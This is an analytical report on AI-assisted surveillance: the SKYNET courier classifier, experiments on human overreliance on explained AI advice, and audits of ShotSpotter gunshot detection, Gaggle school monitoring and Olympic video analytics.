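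The NSA also counted how many of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already "tasked", meaning that the agency had chosen them for monitoring. There were 21, compared with 0.64 expected by chance. This is strong evidence that the classifier found something the agency's analysts also looked for, but weaker evidence that it found couriers, because the agency chose phones on suspicion and the added training examples had passed a filter for "interesting" travel patterns. With the new examples, the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by each known courier's place in the ranking, got worse, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. One courier in second place and six far down the list would be enough for 1/14.

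Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that the random forest is a good algorithm, but he objected to the validation and to the training data, which he called insufficient and unrepresentative (*Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*).

One slide identifies the highest-scoring person who had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore as probably Ahmad Zaidan, labels him a member of al-Qaeda, and notes that he worked for Al Jazeera. Zaidan, a journalist who had interviewed Osama bin Laden, has denied belonging to al-Qaeda. A reporter who meets militants has to travel to where they are, so even an accurate travel pattern might not distinguish his work from a courier's.

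Some press reports claimed more than the slides support. Benton's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* repeats an argument from the news site Ars Technica that combined doubts about the classifier with an estimate of 2,500 to 4,000 people killed by drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004. That estimate covers all strikes, and none has been publicly tied to the classifier's output. The second set of slides includes a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise travel reports. It is not publicly known whether the NSA later refined or dropped the method.

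Zaidan sued the US government because he believed that his inclusion in SKYNET had put him on a list of people it may kill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018), the court let him cite the leaked material but found his claim too speculative. The court was not persuaded that everyone in an intelligence database is on the kill list.

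## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation can help an analyst reject a false alert or make that alert more convincing. Tests on models cannot show which happens, because they leave out the analyst. Most experiments with people use simpler material than surveillance recordings, such as product reviews and mazes. In these experiments, a person judges a case, sees a computer's advice with or without an explanation, and gives a final answer.

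### Two measures of reliance

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes automation bias as trusting a system completely without checking its output, and treats the term as another name for overreliance. It helps to distinguish automation bias, a habit of not checking, from overreliance, an outcome in which someone accepts wrong output that they could have judged better themselves. A careful analyst who studies a misleading highlight may overrely on a detector without any automation bias.

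Accuracy alone does not reveal overreliance, because a person who accepts everything is right whenever the computer is right. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two measures in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces. Both require the person to answer once before seeing the advice and once afterwards:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

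relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept ÷ cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

In an invented example, a control-room operator decides whether each of 20 clips shows a fight.

| First answer | Detector's advice | Clips | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 4 out of 5, or 80%, and relative self-reliance is 1 out of 4, or 25%. The operator's total rises from 13 correct clips to 14, even though the operator gave up three of four correct objections to the detector. The detector alone was also right about 14 clips.

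Self-reliance is based on only four cases here, so it changes by 25 percentage points if the operator decides one clip differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds that research on their validity across fields is still limited. A simpler measure is how often participants changed their first judgment after reading an explanation, which *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) recorded in an experiment on cybersecurity alerts. In the example above, that count would be seven, but it would combine four corrections with three new mistakes.

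### Explanations that made wrong advice more convincing

By 2020, several studies had found that people made better decisions when a computer explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the computer in these studies was usually far more accurate than the people. In a study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the computer alone 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. The explanations might have helped only by persuading people to accept more of the advice, and the computer would have been more accurate without them.

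Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the computer were about equally accurate. Their experiments had 1,626 participants and three tasks, which were judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The computer judged 84% of the reviews correctly and answered 65% of the test questions correctly. Some participants saw its advice and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for an answer to a test question. People judging reviews had a reason not to copy the computer, because copying it would never have earned them the bonus for high accuracy.

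On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when shown the computer's advice and confidence, compared with 84% for the computer alone. Adding highlights for the recommended answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different from 89%. Explanations gave no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

On beer reviews and test questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the computer was right and lowered it when the computer was wrong, so overall accuracy stayed stable. On book reviews, the explanations improved accuracy by 5% even when the computer was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the computer's mistakes there were obvious to most people, who may then have learned to rely on it less. Participants also found out after every answer whether they had been right. A gunshot reviewer would have a harder time learning this way, because they often never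 find out what made a sound.

One version highlighted words for both possible answers when the computer's confidence was low, to prevent overreliance. People then agreed with the computer less often in those cases, but doubting its advice was not enough to identify the right answer, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

### When checking became cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people often accept wrong advice because checking it takes more effort than it seems worth. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time.

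In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and the others also saw a highlighted path to it. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. The highlighted path made no detectable difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, because people still had to trace them through the maze.

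Vasconcelos and colleagues also made the mistakes more obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions. In an experiment with 114 people, overreliance fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from one cent to 50 cents. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that changed incentives also significantly reduced overreliance in an experiment with 180 people. It argues that overreliance comes partly from how the work rewards people, not only from the people themselves. By the same reasoning, an employer who rewards reviewers only for speed gives them a reason to skip checks.

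The maze experiments give good evidence that people respond to how hard it is to check an answer, because the researchers varied the difficulty and behaviour changed with it. But whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake. Explanations in surveillance software don't always reveal errors this way. If a detector mistakes an umbrella for a rifle, it can draw as neat a box around the umbrella as it would around a real rifle.

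### Explanations as a way to check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that, in general, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A path through a maze does this, as does a passage from a trusted source that gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm. Highlighted words of praise in a film review don't verify that the review is positive, because a reviewer can praise the special effects and still call the film terrible.

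Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people check the computer's advice. In all five tasks where they did, the person and computer together outperformed either one alone. The pair also outperformed either one alone in three of the other 24 tasks, but so did pairs in which the person saw only the advice and the computer's confidence in it. The remaining 21 tasks showed no such gain. The pattern fits the argument well, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks after the results were known, when it is easy to call an explanation checkable because it worked. A stricter test would classify the explanations before running the experiments.

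They also argue that, for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness. A heat map that points at a visible pistol helps the reviewer even if the score depended on something else. A complete list of the detector's weights would be faithful but useless to the reviewer. Faithfulness matters more to the people who test and repair the detector, because they need to know what it will do with the next clip.

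If explanations are judged by whether they help people check an alert, the full tweet behind a protest forecast is better than the waveform behind a gunshot alert, which doesn't show whether the sound was a gunshot. Often the evidence can refute an alert but not confirm it. A clear view of an umbrella shows that a gun alert is wrong, but a dark blur leaves the viewer unable to tell.

### Newer results

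According to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a meta-analysis found no significant difference in people's performance with and without explanations of a computer's advice. Newer experiments suggest one reason is that an explanation can improve one of the two kinds of reliance and worsen the other.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that showed examples with ones that listed important features. People who saw examples switched to correct advice more often than those who saw only features, by between 0.3% and 32.9%. But they kept their own correct answers when the advice was wrong less often than people who saw no explanation, by between 1.0% and 24.6%. These ranges are wide, so the study establishes the direction of the effects better than their size. A screen that displayed a new sound beside confirmed gunshots might have the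 same two effects, though the study did not test gunshot sounds.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the software presented its advice. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference, so the overall gain did not come from catching more errors. The paper warns against reading that gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

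People may do better to look at the evidence behind an AI's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a study in which participants who said they relied on the AI more also used its explanations more often, while those who used the underlying evidence said they relied on the AI less. This correlation does not show that offering evidence reduces overreliance, because people who distrusted the AI from the start may have gone to the evidence for that reason.

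### A chat and a dashboard for drone alerts

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of security alerts in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. "Intrusion" here means a cyberattack on a drone's network, such as false signals or a flood of traffic. The 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning, but the paper does not describe them as working drone operators. Each participant audited 20 alerts after the event. The researchers chose the alerts so that the detector was right about 14 and wrong about six, and its confidence did not reveal which it had got wrong.

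One group saw only the detector's verdict. A second had a dashboard that showed which features had influenced the verdict, what changes to the alert would have led to a different verdict, and what happened when the user changed a value. A third could ask a language model about the same information, so the second and third groups had the same evidence, presented differently.

| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
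|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct final answers | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both displays improved accuracy, but much of the improvement could have come from following the detector more often, since someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%. The fall in self-reliance supports this reading. People who had only the verdict kept more than half of their correct objections, while people with the chat kept about one in nine. They also rated the chat slightly more useful than the dashboard.

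The difference between the chat and the dashboard is less certain than it looks in the table, because individual results varied widely and each group had only 19 people. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the chat's disadvantage in self-reliance between −0.07 and 0.43 compared with the dashboard, so that difference could be due to chance. Compared with no explanation, the disadvantage is between 0.21 and 0.71. The paper's significance tests for its reliance measures also look too strong for so few people.

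An analyst working with network data or gunshot recordings cannot simply look at the scene, as they could with video. When the software gives a fluent answer in place of a table of numbers, the analyst has even less reason to open the table. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the software should slow analysts down when its confidence is low, for example by making them match its answer to a trend in the data before they confirm the alert.

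### Effective and misleading explanations

*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 32 people saw pictures of products, some with defects, together with a computer's verdict and explanation. In 582 responses, participants said whether the verdict seemed correct and whether the explanation had helped. The researchers separately counted cases where an explanation that participants called helpful may have led them to the wrong answer.

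When a participant found an explanation at least partly helpful, the researchers called it "effective" if the participant judged the verdict correctly and "misleading" if they judged it wrongly. They compared their system, which bases its score largely on named concepts such as "hole" or "uneven tone", with two systems that write descriptions in sentences.

| System | Fully helpful | Effective | Misleading |
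|---|---|---|---|
| CONVAD (named concepts) | 55.6% | 73.5% | 3.1% |
| Anomaly-OV (written description) | 59.2% | 60.7% | 11.7% |
| AnomalyGPT (written description) | 33.2% | 33.2% | 18.4% |

Anomaly-OV's explanations were fully helpful more often than CONVAD's, but they also misled people almost four times as often. A buyer who compared only how often explanations were fully helpful would choose Anomaly-OV. The distinction between helpful and misleading explanations also applies well to surveillance, where a vendor could report the rate of each for true and false alerts.

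These percentages do not apply to surveillance, partly because they depend on how accurate each detector was. If participants called every verdict correct and every explanation helpful, the explanations of a detector that is right 97% of the time would count as 97% effective and 3% misleading, even though nobody had checked anything. Participants also gave no answer before they saw the explanation, so the study cannot show whether it changed their minds. And they were looking at still pictures of products, in which a crack stays visible, whereas a weapon in a corridor may appear in only a few blurred frames of video.

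### Police officers and patrol maps

A brief search found no experiment that tested explanations of alerts with CCTV operators or intelligence analysts. The closest studies with police officers concern predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime is likely to help police plan patrols. Officers have no recording to check against a forecast, so these studies reveal more about trust than about spotting false alerts.

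In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested a realistic mock system with Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment, and explanations had no effect on their trust. This is evidence against the idea that officers accept whatever a computer recommends. But officers who follow only the advice they agree with benefit less from the system, because they will reject some correct but surprising recommendations along with some wrong ones.

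Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025) followed with *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, whose title is based on an officer's remark. They recruited 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people without police experience. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, chose where to send a patrol, saw an AI's choice, and decided again within three minutes. The AI gave no explanation, a written one, a visual one or a combination.

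No type of explanation improved any measure of appropriate trust in either group. Officers who saw the combined explanation reported more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. However, the 12 officers were spread over four conditions, so only about three saw the combined explanation. On average, the officers chose correctly in four of eight rounds and the other group in three. The researchers set the AI to be right in four of the eight as well, since nobody can know for certain where a patrol would have prevented a crime.

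The participants' comments help explain these results. Half of the officers wrote that they had followed their own reasoning before looking at the AI's recommendation. Twelve of the people without police experience said they accepted the AI's answer when an explanation was hard to follow. Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect this if checking takes too much effort.

### Why the listener study does not settle gunshot review

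When the task is listening, a person may add nothing to the machine's performance. In the 2022 study that Geoffrey Morrison cited in his criticism of ShotSpotter, a voice-recognition system did better than every listener. People recognize voices every day, so the result shows that familiarity with a sound doesn't guarantee skill at identifying it.

But recognising a speaker is a different task from classifying a bang. To decide whether a recording contains a particular person, a listener has to judge small differences between people who may sound alike. A gunshot reviewer chooses among kinds of sound, and some of the machine's mistakes may be easy to hear. Practice on many similar recordings could also help the reviewer, though without reliable feedback it can strengthen a mistaken habit.

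The study also compared people with a machine, but the company needs to know whether a reviewer improves the machine's decisions. Bansal and colleagues note that a less accurate partner may still be valuable if the two make different errors. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine could therefore still correct more errors than they introduce. To find out whether this happens, the company would have to compare the machine's answers before and after review.

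### Rare events and short deadlines

Wrong advice was fairly uncommon in most of these experiments. The computer was wrong in 16% of the reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study, 20% of the mazes and 30% of the drone alerts. A gun detector in schools may produce thousands of false alerts for each real gun, so the people checking its alerts would soon learn to expect false ones instead of trusting the software by default.

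That expectation can also make people miss real targets. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of the additional misses disappeared when people could correct the answer they had just given, which suggests that many came from responding too quickly. A button that reopens the last dismissed alert might therefore prevent some misses, but it would not help a reviewer who never recognised what the alert had flagged, such as a gun.

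Rare events also make reliance hard to measure. With one real gun in a school year, a reviewer's relative AI reliance can only be 0% or 100%, and it is undefined if the reviewer recognises the gun at first sight. A school would have to insert staged events to get a useful figure. Airports similarly project artificial weapons into X-ray images of real bags. But staged events make guns appear more often than usual, so reviewers may miss fewer of them than in ordinary work.

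Time pressure makes it harder to check advice. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study took about 17 seconds to judge a review and about a minute to answer a test question, while ShotSpotter has to classify a sound and alert the police within a minute. Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument implies that a shorter deadline will make people accept more wrong advice, unless the explanation is very quick to check. But their experiments varied the difficulty and the reward, not the time limit. The prediction also assumes that accepting the advice is the easiest choice, but someone who has dismissed hundreds of false alerts may find it easier to dismiss the next one.

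### Ignoring correct alerts

Efforts to reduce overreliance can lead people to reject more correct alerts. One method, cognitive forcing, makes people stop and think, for example by delaying the advice. According to *Does More Advice Help?*, it can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, the failure to accept correct advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the same trade-off in an earlier study, where people with forcing accepted less wrong advice but also less correct advice. Nguyen and colleagues' proposal to slow operators down would therefore need testing on both correct and wrong alerts. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) define appropriate reliance in police work as neither stubborn rejection nor complacent acceptance.

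*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes that software adjust its help to how much the user trusts it. When trust is low, the software adds an explanation supporting its advice, which is meant to make people reject fewer correct recommendations without accepting many more wrong ones. This could help an operator who has stopped trusting a good detector. But if the operator distrusts the detector because most of its alerts are false, the explanation would be an argument against reasonable distrust.

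A faithful explanation can also make a correct alert look wrong. Fok and Weld describe such an alert as right for the wrong reason. If a system flags a man with a pistol mainly because bystanders are running away, a faithful heat map highlights the bystanders, and a reviewer who expects to see the gun highlighted may dismiss the alert as a mistake. An unfaithful map that highlighted the pistol would have led the reviewer to the right decision.

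Neither reliance measure takes into account the consequences of such an error. Fok and Weld prefer to judge people by their strategy rather than by single outcomes, so relying on whoever is more likely to be right counts as appropriate even when it turns out badly. For a gun detector with one real alert in 3,600, a reviewer who dismissed every alert would be right 99.97% of the time but would miss the only gun. A test of reviewers therefore needs separate figures for real and false alerts, and someone has to decide how many unnecessary police responses are acceptable to avoid missing one gun.

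## Audits of detectors in use

When a city receives 50,000 gunshot alerts, its auditors have to use police records to work out what made each sound, and officers wrote those records after the alerts had sent them to the scene. Researchers who test people on mazes or drone alerts already know which answers are wrong, because they chose them.

### What police found after gunshot alerts

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts to which the city sent police between January 2020 and May 2021. In 4,556 cases, or 9.1%, officers recorded an offence that was probably gun-related. Another 8,346 alerts had no recorded outcome, and excluding them raises the share to 10.9%.

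These offences are only a rough measure of shootings. The 4,556 include 1,048 records of unlawful use or possession of firearms or ammunition, which do not show that anyone fired a shot. The Inspector General did not count 766 records of damage to vehicles or property as gun-related, although bullets may have caused some of it. The data include up to 8,379 alerts marked as duplicates, which lower the share if officers recorded the evidence only once. Adding all the damage records and removing all the duplicates would raise the share to only about 16% of recorded outcomes.

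The most common outcome was "Other Police Service", in 70.5% of completed records. Readers cannot tell from this code whether officers searched the street for shell casings or drove past.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) separates gunshot alerts that police found to be wrong from those they could not resolve. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122 as shootings, attributed 47 to other causes, such as firecrackers, and could not confirm the other 771. The confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20% in the eight months the auditors sampled. The auditors chose some of those months deliberately, so the range does not describe the whole contract.

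Two analyses of Detroit appeared in 2026. Ramjee and Wong (2026) describe their team's study, which was then still under peer review and used police records obtained through a freedom of information request. Of 5,853 alerts from the system's first deployment, 798, or 13.6%, led to the recovery of at least one firearm, but only two led to an arrest. Police who recover hundreds of illegal guns would normally make more than two arrests, so the firearm and arrest fields in the records may not record what their names suggest, or the police may have recorded most arrests elsewhere.

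Michigan Advance's *As Detroit weighs renewal, ShotSpotter data raises cost-benefit questions* (2026) used later figures from the company. Officers recovered shell casings after just over 12% of 24,225 alerts, found witnesses after just over 2%, and aided a victim after less than 1%. The article dates these alerts to 2024 and 2025, but the company referred in its reply to more than 24,000 alerts over three years. The disagreement affects the number of alerts per year but not the percentages.

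| City and period | Alerts | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | 50,176 | Record of a probably gun-related offence | 9.1% |
| New York, June 2023 | 940 | Casings, gun, video, witness, victim, arrest or 911 call | 13% |
| Detroit, first deployment, data to November 2022 | 5,853 | Firearm recovered | 13.6% |
| Detroit, 2024 to 2025 according to Michigan Advance | 24,225 | Shell casings recovered | Just over 12% |

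New York and Detroit report similar shares of confirmed alerts but define confirmation differently. New York accepts a 911 call reporting a shooting, so a caller who mistakes a firework for a gunshot can confirm a false alert. Detroit counts an alert only if officers recover physical evidence.

### What a failed search means

An officer may find nothing because nobody fired a gun, or because the evidence is gone. The Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor's *Overview of Municipal Evaluations on Gunshot Detection Systems* (2024) summarizes the company's reply to Chicago, which listed several reasons officers may find no evidence after a shooting. The officer may arrive late or have little time to search, the shooter may pick up the casings, and witnesses may leave or refuse to talk. The gun may also be a revolver, which keeps its casings in the cylinder.

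The confirmed share therefore combines two unknown quantities:

confirmed share = precision × chance that police find evidence after a real shot

The formula assumes that police never confirm a false alert. With 13% of New York's alerts confirmed, precision would be about 87% if police found evidence after 15% of real shots, 26% if they found it after half, and 16% after 80%. The audit cannot show which of these is closest. Since police confirmed 13% of the June alerts and ruled out 5%, the share that were real could be anywhere from 13% to 95%.

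A failed search is weak evidence against an alert. Suppose 70% of alerts are real and police find something after a quarter of real shots. They will confirm 17.5% of all alerts, and a failed search will lower the probability that an alert is real only from 70% to 64%. The drop would be much larger if police usually found casings after real shots, so an auditor needs to know how good the searches are. In New York, officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert, but the audit does not measure how often a search of that length finds casings that are there.

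Both sides have treated the unconfirmed alerts as support for their case. *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims*, a brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School against renewing Detroit's contract, uses the phrase "false positive" and cites a Chicago study in which 89% of alerts led to no gun-related crime. That percentage includes real shots that left no trace. The company claims in its reply to Chicago that an alert is digital evidence of gunfire because it includes a recording, a time and a place. A recording can help a specialist decide what made a sound, but the fact that the system issued an alert doesn't prove that the sound was gunfire.

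SoundThinking makes a better argument in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, which describes the report as an audit of how police used the tool, not of how well it worked. The Inspector General did not measure the classifier's error rate, and admitted that poor records might prevent any well-informed judgment of the system's value. But the audit shows that the city sent officers to tens of thousands of alerts without being able to tell how many were real.

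### Where the 97% comes from

The company responded to the Chicago report by saying that its system is 97% accurate, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). The figure comes from the company's records of mistakes that its customers reported. Edgeworth Analytics, a consultancy the company hired, reviewed those records in 2021 and supported the figure.

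Suppose the company publishes 1,000 alerts, and its customers report that five were false and that the system missed 25 shootings. Counted this way, accuracy is 995 correct alerts out of 1,025 incidents, or 97%. If fireworks had set off another 300 of these alerts, but officers found an empty street and reported nothing, the published accuracy would still be 97%. Only 695 alerts would have been correct, so the true accuracy would be 68%.

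Edgeworth checked whether customers who report errors more readily have lower accuracy, and found that it made little difference. This counters the suspicion that a few police departments inflate the average by failing to report errors. But the check can't account for errors that no department could identify, such as an alert set off by a firework. In New York, police found another cause for only 47 of the June alerts (5%) and could not determine the cause of 82%. If the department reported all 47 as errors and the company counted the rest as correct, the alerts would appear 95% accurate.

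The 97% figure therefore does not come from testing the system on sounds of known origin. The live-fire tests by Calhoun and colleagues used known gunshots, but they measured how well the system located the shots, not how well it distinguished them from fireworks.

New York's contract has a similar weakness. It requires a performance rate of 90%, which the city calculates as follows:

performance = published alerts ÷ (published alerts + missed shootings + shootings classified as other noises)

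In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter published 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and misclassified five, for a rate of 105 ÷ 135, or 78%. Another 165 alerts that month, all for firecrackers, would have raised the rate to 270 ÷ 300, or 90%. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, the New York City Comptroller therefore objects that the contract rewards over-reporting and has no penalty for false positives. The audit does not show that the company acted on this incentive.

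The formula also counts every published alert as a success, confirmed or not, but includes missed shootings only when police learn of them by other means. The highest share of alerts that the auditors found to be confirmed shootings citywide in any sampled month was 20%. If that share applied to Manhattan's 105 alerts, the system would have sent alerts for 21 of 51 confirmed shootings, or 41%.

The system fell short of the contract's 90% standard in Manhattan in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022. The company attributed this to noise, dense buildings and the construction of the Harlem area. It moved and replaced sensors, and the rate was above 90% in every borough in the first half of 2023.

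### Comparing alerts with phone calls

A pilot in Durham, North Carolina, allows a more useful comparison because researchers at Duke University counted both sensor alerts and 911 calls in the same area for a year. This table gives approximate numbers, calculated from the percentages that the Minneapolis auditor's overview reports for the pilot.

| How police heard of the gunfire | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
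|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter only | 825 | 73 | 9% |
| 911 only | 405 | 113 | 28% |
| Both | 217 | 96 | 44% |

Police confirmed reports that came only from callers about three times as often as alerts that came only from sensors. Missing shell casings cannot easily explain the whole difference, because a shooter can pick up casings whether or not anyone calls. But callers may report indoor shootings, which the sensors are not meant to detect, or say they have seen a victim, and such incidents are easier to confirm. The comparison suggests that sensor alerts were less reliable than calls, but it does not show by how much.

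The same table contains the best evidence for the system. The 73 confirmed incidents with no 911 call were 26% of all confirmed gunfire in the area. According to the Duke study, alerts without a call added seven incidents with an arrest and 71 with casings or other evidence, almost doubling the number of incidents with evidence. New York's auditors found a similar share, with no matching 911 call for 33 of the 122 shootings that police confirmed after an alert in June 2023.

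SoundThinking's *The Real Math Behind Detroit's Gunshot Detection Debate* claims that about 90% of Detroit's gunfire produces no 911 call, but gives no calculation for that figure. The company writes that the response time to these incidents without sensors is "never". The Chicago Inspector General's report mentions a Brookings Institution study of Washington, DC, in which only 12.4% of gunfire led to a call. That study took its gunfire incidents from ShotSpotter data, so any false alerts would count as gunfire that residents failed to report.

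In Durham, the share of gunfire incidents with no call depends heavily on which sensor alerts are counted. Counting every alert as gunfire gives 1,042 incidents, of which 79% had no call. Counting only those that police confirmed gives 169, of which 43% had no call. The first percentage is too high if some of the alerts were false. The second is probably too low, because a caller can lead police to a witness or the right doorway, which makes confirmation more likely.

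Sensors may also change whether people call. Ramjee and Wong report that 911 calls about gunfire in the covered parts of Detroit initially fell by 47%, then returned to their earlier level after about a year. The Ford School's brief gives the fall as 42.1%. Some residents may have stopped calling because they expected the sensors to alert police. During that year, police learned only from sensors about some gunfire that somebody would otherwise have phoned in.

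In Durham, ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26 of the 52 incidents in which someone was wounded or killed, while residents called 911 about 50. Human or system error caused eight of the misses. In one incident with both a call and an alert, officers arrived in time to give first aid, which may have helped save a life.

### Whether police arrive sooner

In June 2023, New York police took an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds to reach the scene of a ShotSpotter alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds to reach the scene of a 911 call about outdoor shots. The police department argues that the real advantage is greater because callers hesitate before they phone, and that delay is not recorded. In Durham, the median response time to 911 reports fell by 1.2 minutes in the pilot area compared with the rest of the city.

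In Detroit, whether police responded faster to gunshot alerts or 911 calls depends on which average is used. Michigan Advance calculated a mean response time of just over 39 minutes for alerts and about 12 for 911 calls, but medians of 6.9 and 7.6 minutes. A few very long delays raise the mean, so the median better describes a typical alert. Daniel Lawrence, a researcher at the CNA Corporation who studies these systems, warned that the two groups are hard to compare because one shooting can produce both an alert and several calls. Ramjee and Wong's team found no difference in officer response times.

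Alerts may also delay officers' other work. Chicago turned off its gunshot detection system in September 2024. An analysis published by the UChicago Justice Project in May 2026 found that responses to urgent calls then became 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had had sensors, about twice the improvement elsewhere. In *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, the company SoundThinking objects that the analysis left out calls about gunshots. Leaving them out is reasonable when testing whether alerts had kept officers from other emergencies, but the result cannot show whether shooting victims now wait longer. Areas with sensors also differed from the others in ways that could affect response times.

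Cities have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. Durham's council ended its programme in 2024. New York's police renewed theirs for three years despite the audit, arguing that losing it would endanger officers and the public. *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter* (Bratton, Morial and Clark, 2024) defends the system on the company's behalf by citing a recent rise in shootings, which is evidence that a response is needed but not of how well ShotSpotter works. Detroit's council narrowly renewed its contract on 30 June 2026 (Kinchen, 2026, *Detroit City Council extends contract with controversial ShotSpotter program*).

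Before that vote, Detroit's police and the company had cited arrests. The company counts 373 in 2024. Ramjee and Wong note that the police chief gave two totals for 2025, 78 and 256. These figures don't directly contradict the study's two arrests, because they cover different years. The counting rules may also differ, since a police department could credit an alert with an arrest that detectives made weeks later from a matched casing. Without a published counting rule, an arrest total is weak evidence of how well the detector works.

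### Messages that schools judged to be harmless

School officials who receive a text alert can usually read the message, so they can determine whether the alert was right more often than police who arrive at an empty street. The Associated Press reported in 2025 on Gaggle, a service that scans what pupils write and store in their school accounts. The AP used a public records request to obtain data on more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle had flagged in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials had judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework.

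These are the officials' judgments, and "non-issue" can cover several things. The software may have misread an essay, or correctly found a topic on its list that needed no action. Officials can also dismiss a real warning. The records leave out threats that the software never flagged. Officials thought about a third of the alerts concerned something worth attention. That is far better than the one real alert in 3,600 in the school gun example, but pupils in trouble are also much more common than pupils with guns.

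Lawrence officials said the service had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If that is right, a few per cent of the alerts may have been very valuable. Gaggle has claimed to have saved thousands of lives. A counsellor can establish that a pupil wrote about suicide and received help, but not that the pupil would otherwise have died, or that no friend or teacher would have noticed. An estimate of lives saved needs a comparison with similar schools that do not use the service. It also has to allow for pupils who stop writing about their feelings because they know software scans their accounts.

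### Cameras in Paris, Mannheim and London

France allowed police and transport operators to test event detectors on live video around the 2024 Olympics. The law listed eight kinds of event and banned facial recognition. An official evaluation committee led by the jurist Christian Vigouroux reported in early 2025 that the results varied widely between operators, places and camera positions.

The software worked best on events with a simple spatial definition. It usually detected a person entering a closed area or a vehicle going the wrong way, because an operator can mark the area or the permitted direction on the picture in advance. Estimates of crowd density varied, and counts were less reliable when people stood close together. Sudden crowd movements were even harder to detect, because people hurrying from a train can look much like people fleeing.

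At the railway company SNCF, 62% of 270 abandoned-object alerts were false, and only 21 were relevant to staff. The rest, about 80, presumably showed real objects that gave no reason to act. Counting these three groups separately is more informative than giving a single accuracy figure because it distinguishes a detector that mistakes a bench for a suitcase from one that correctly reports a suitcase whose owner is standing nearby. The first problem calls for a better classifier, while the second calls for a different rule about when to send an alert.

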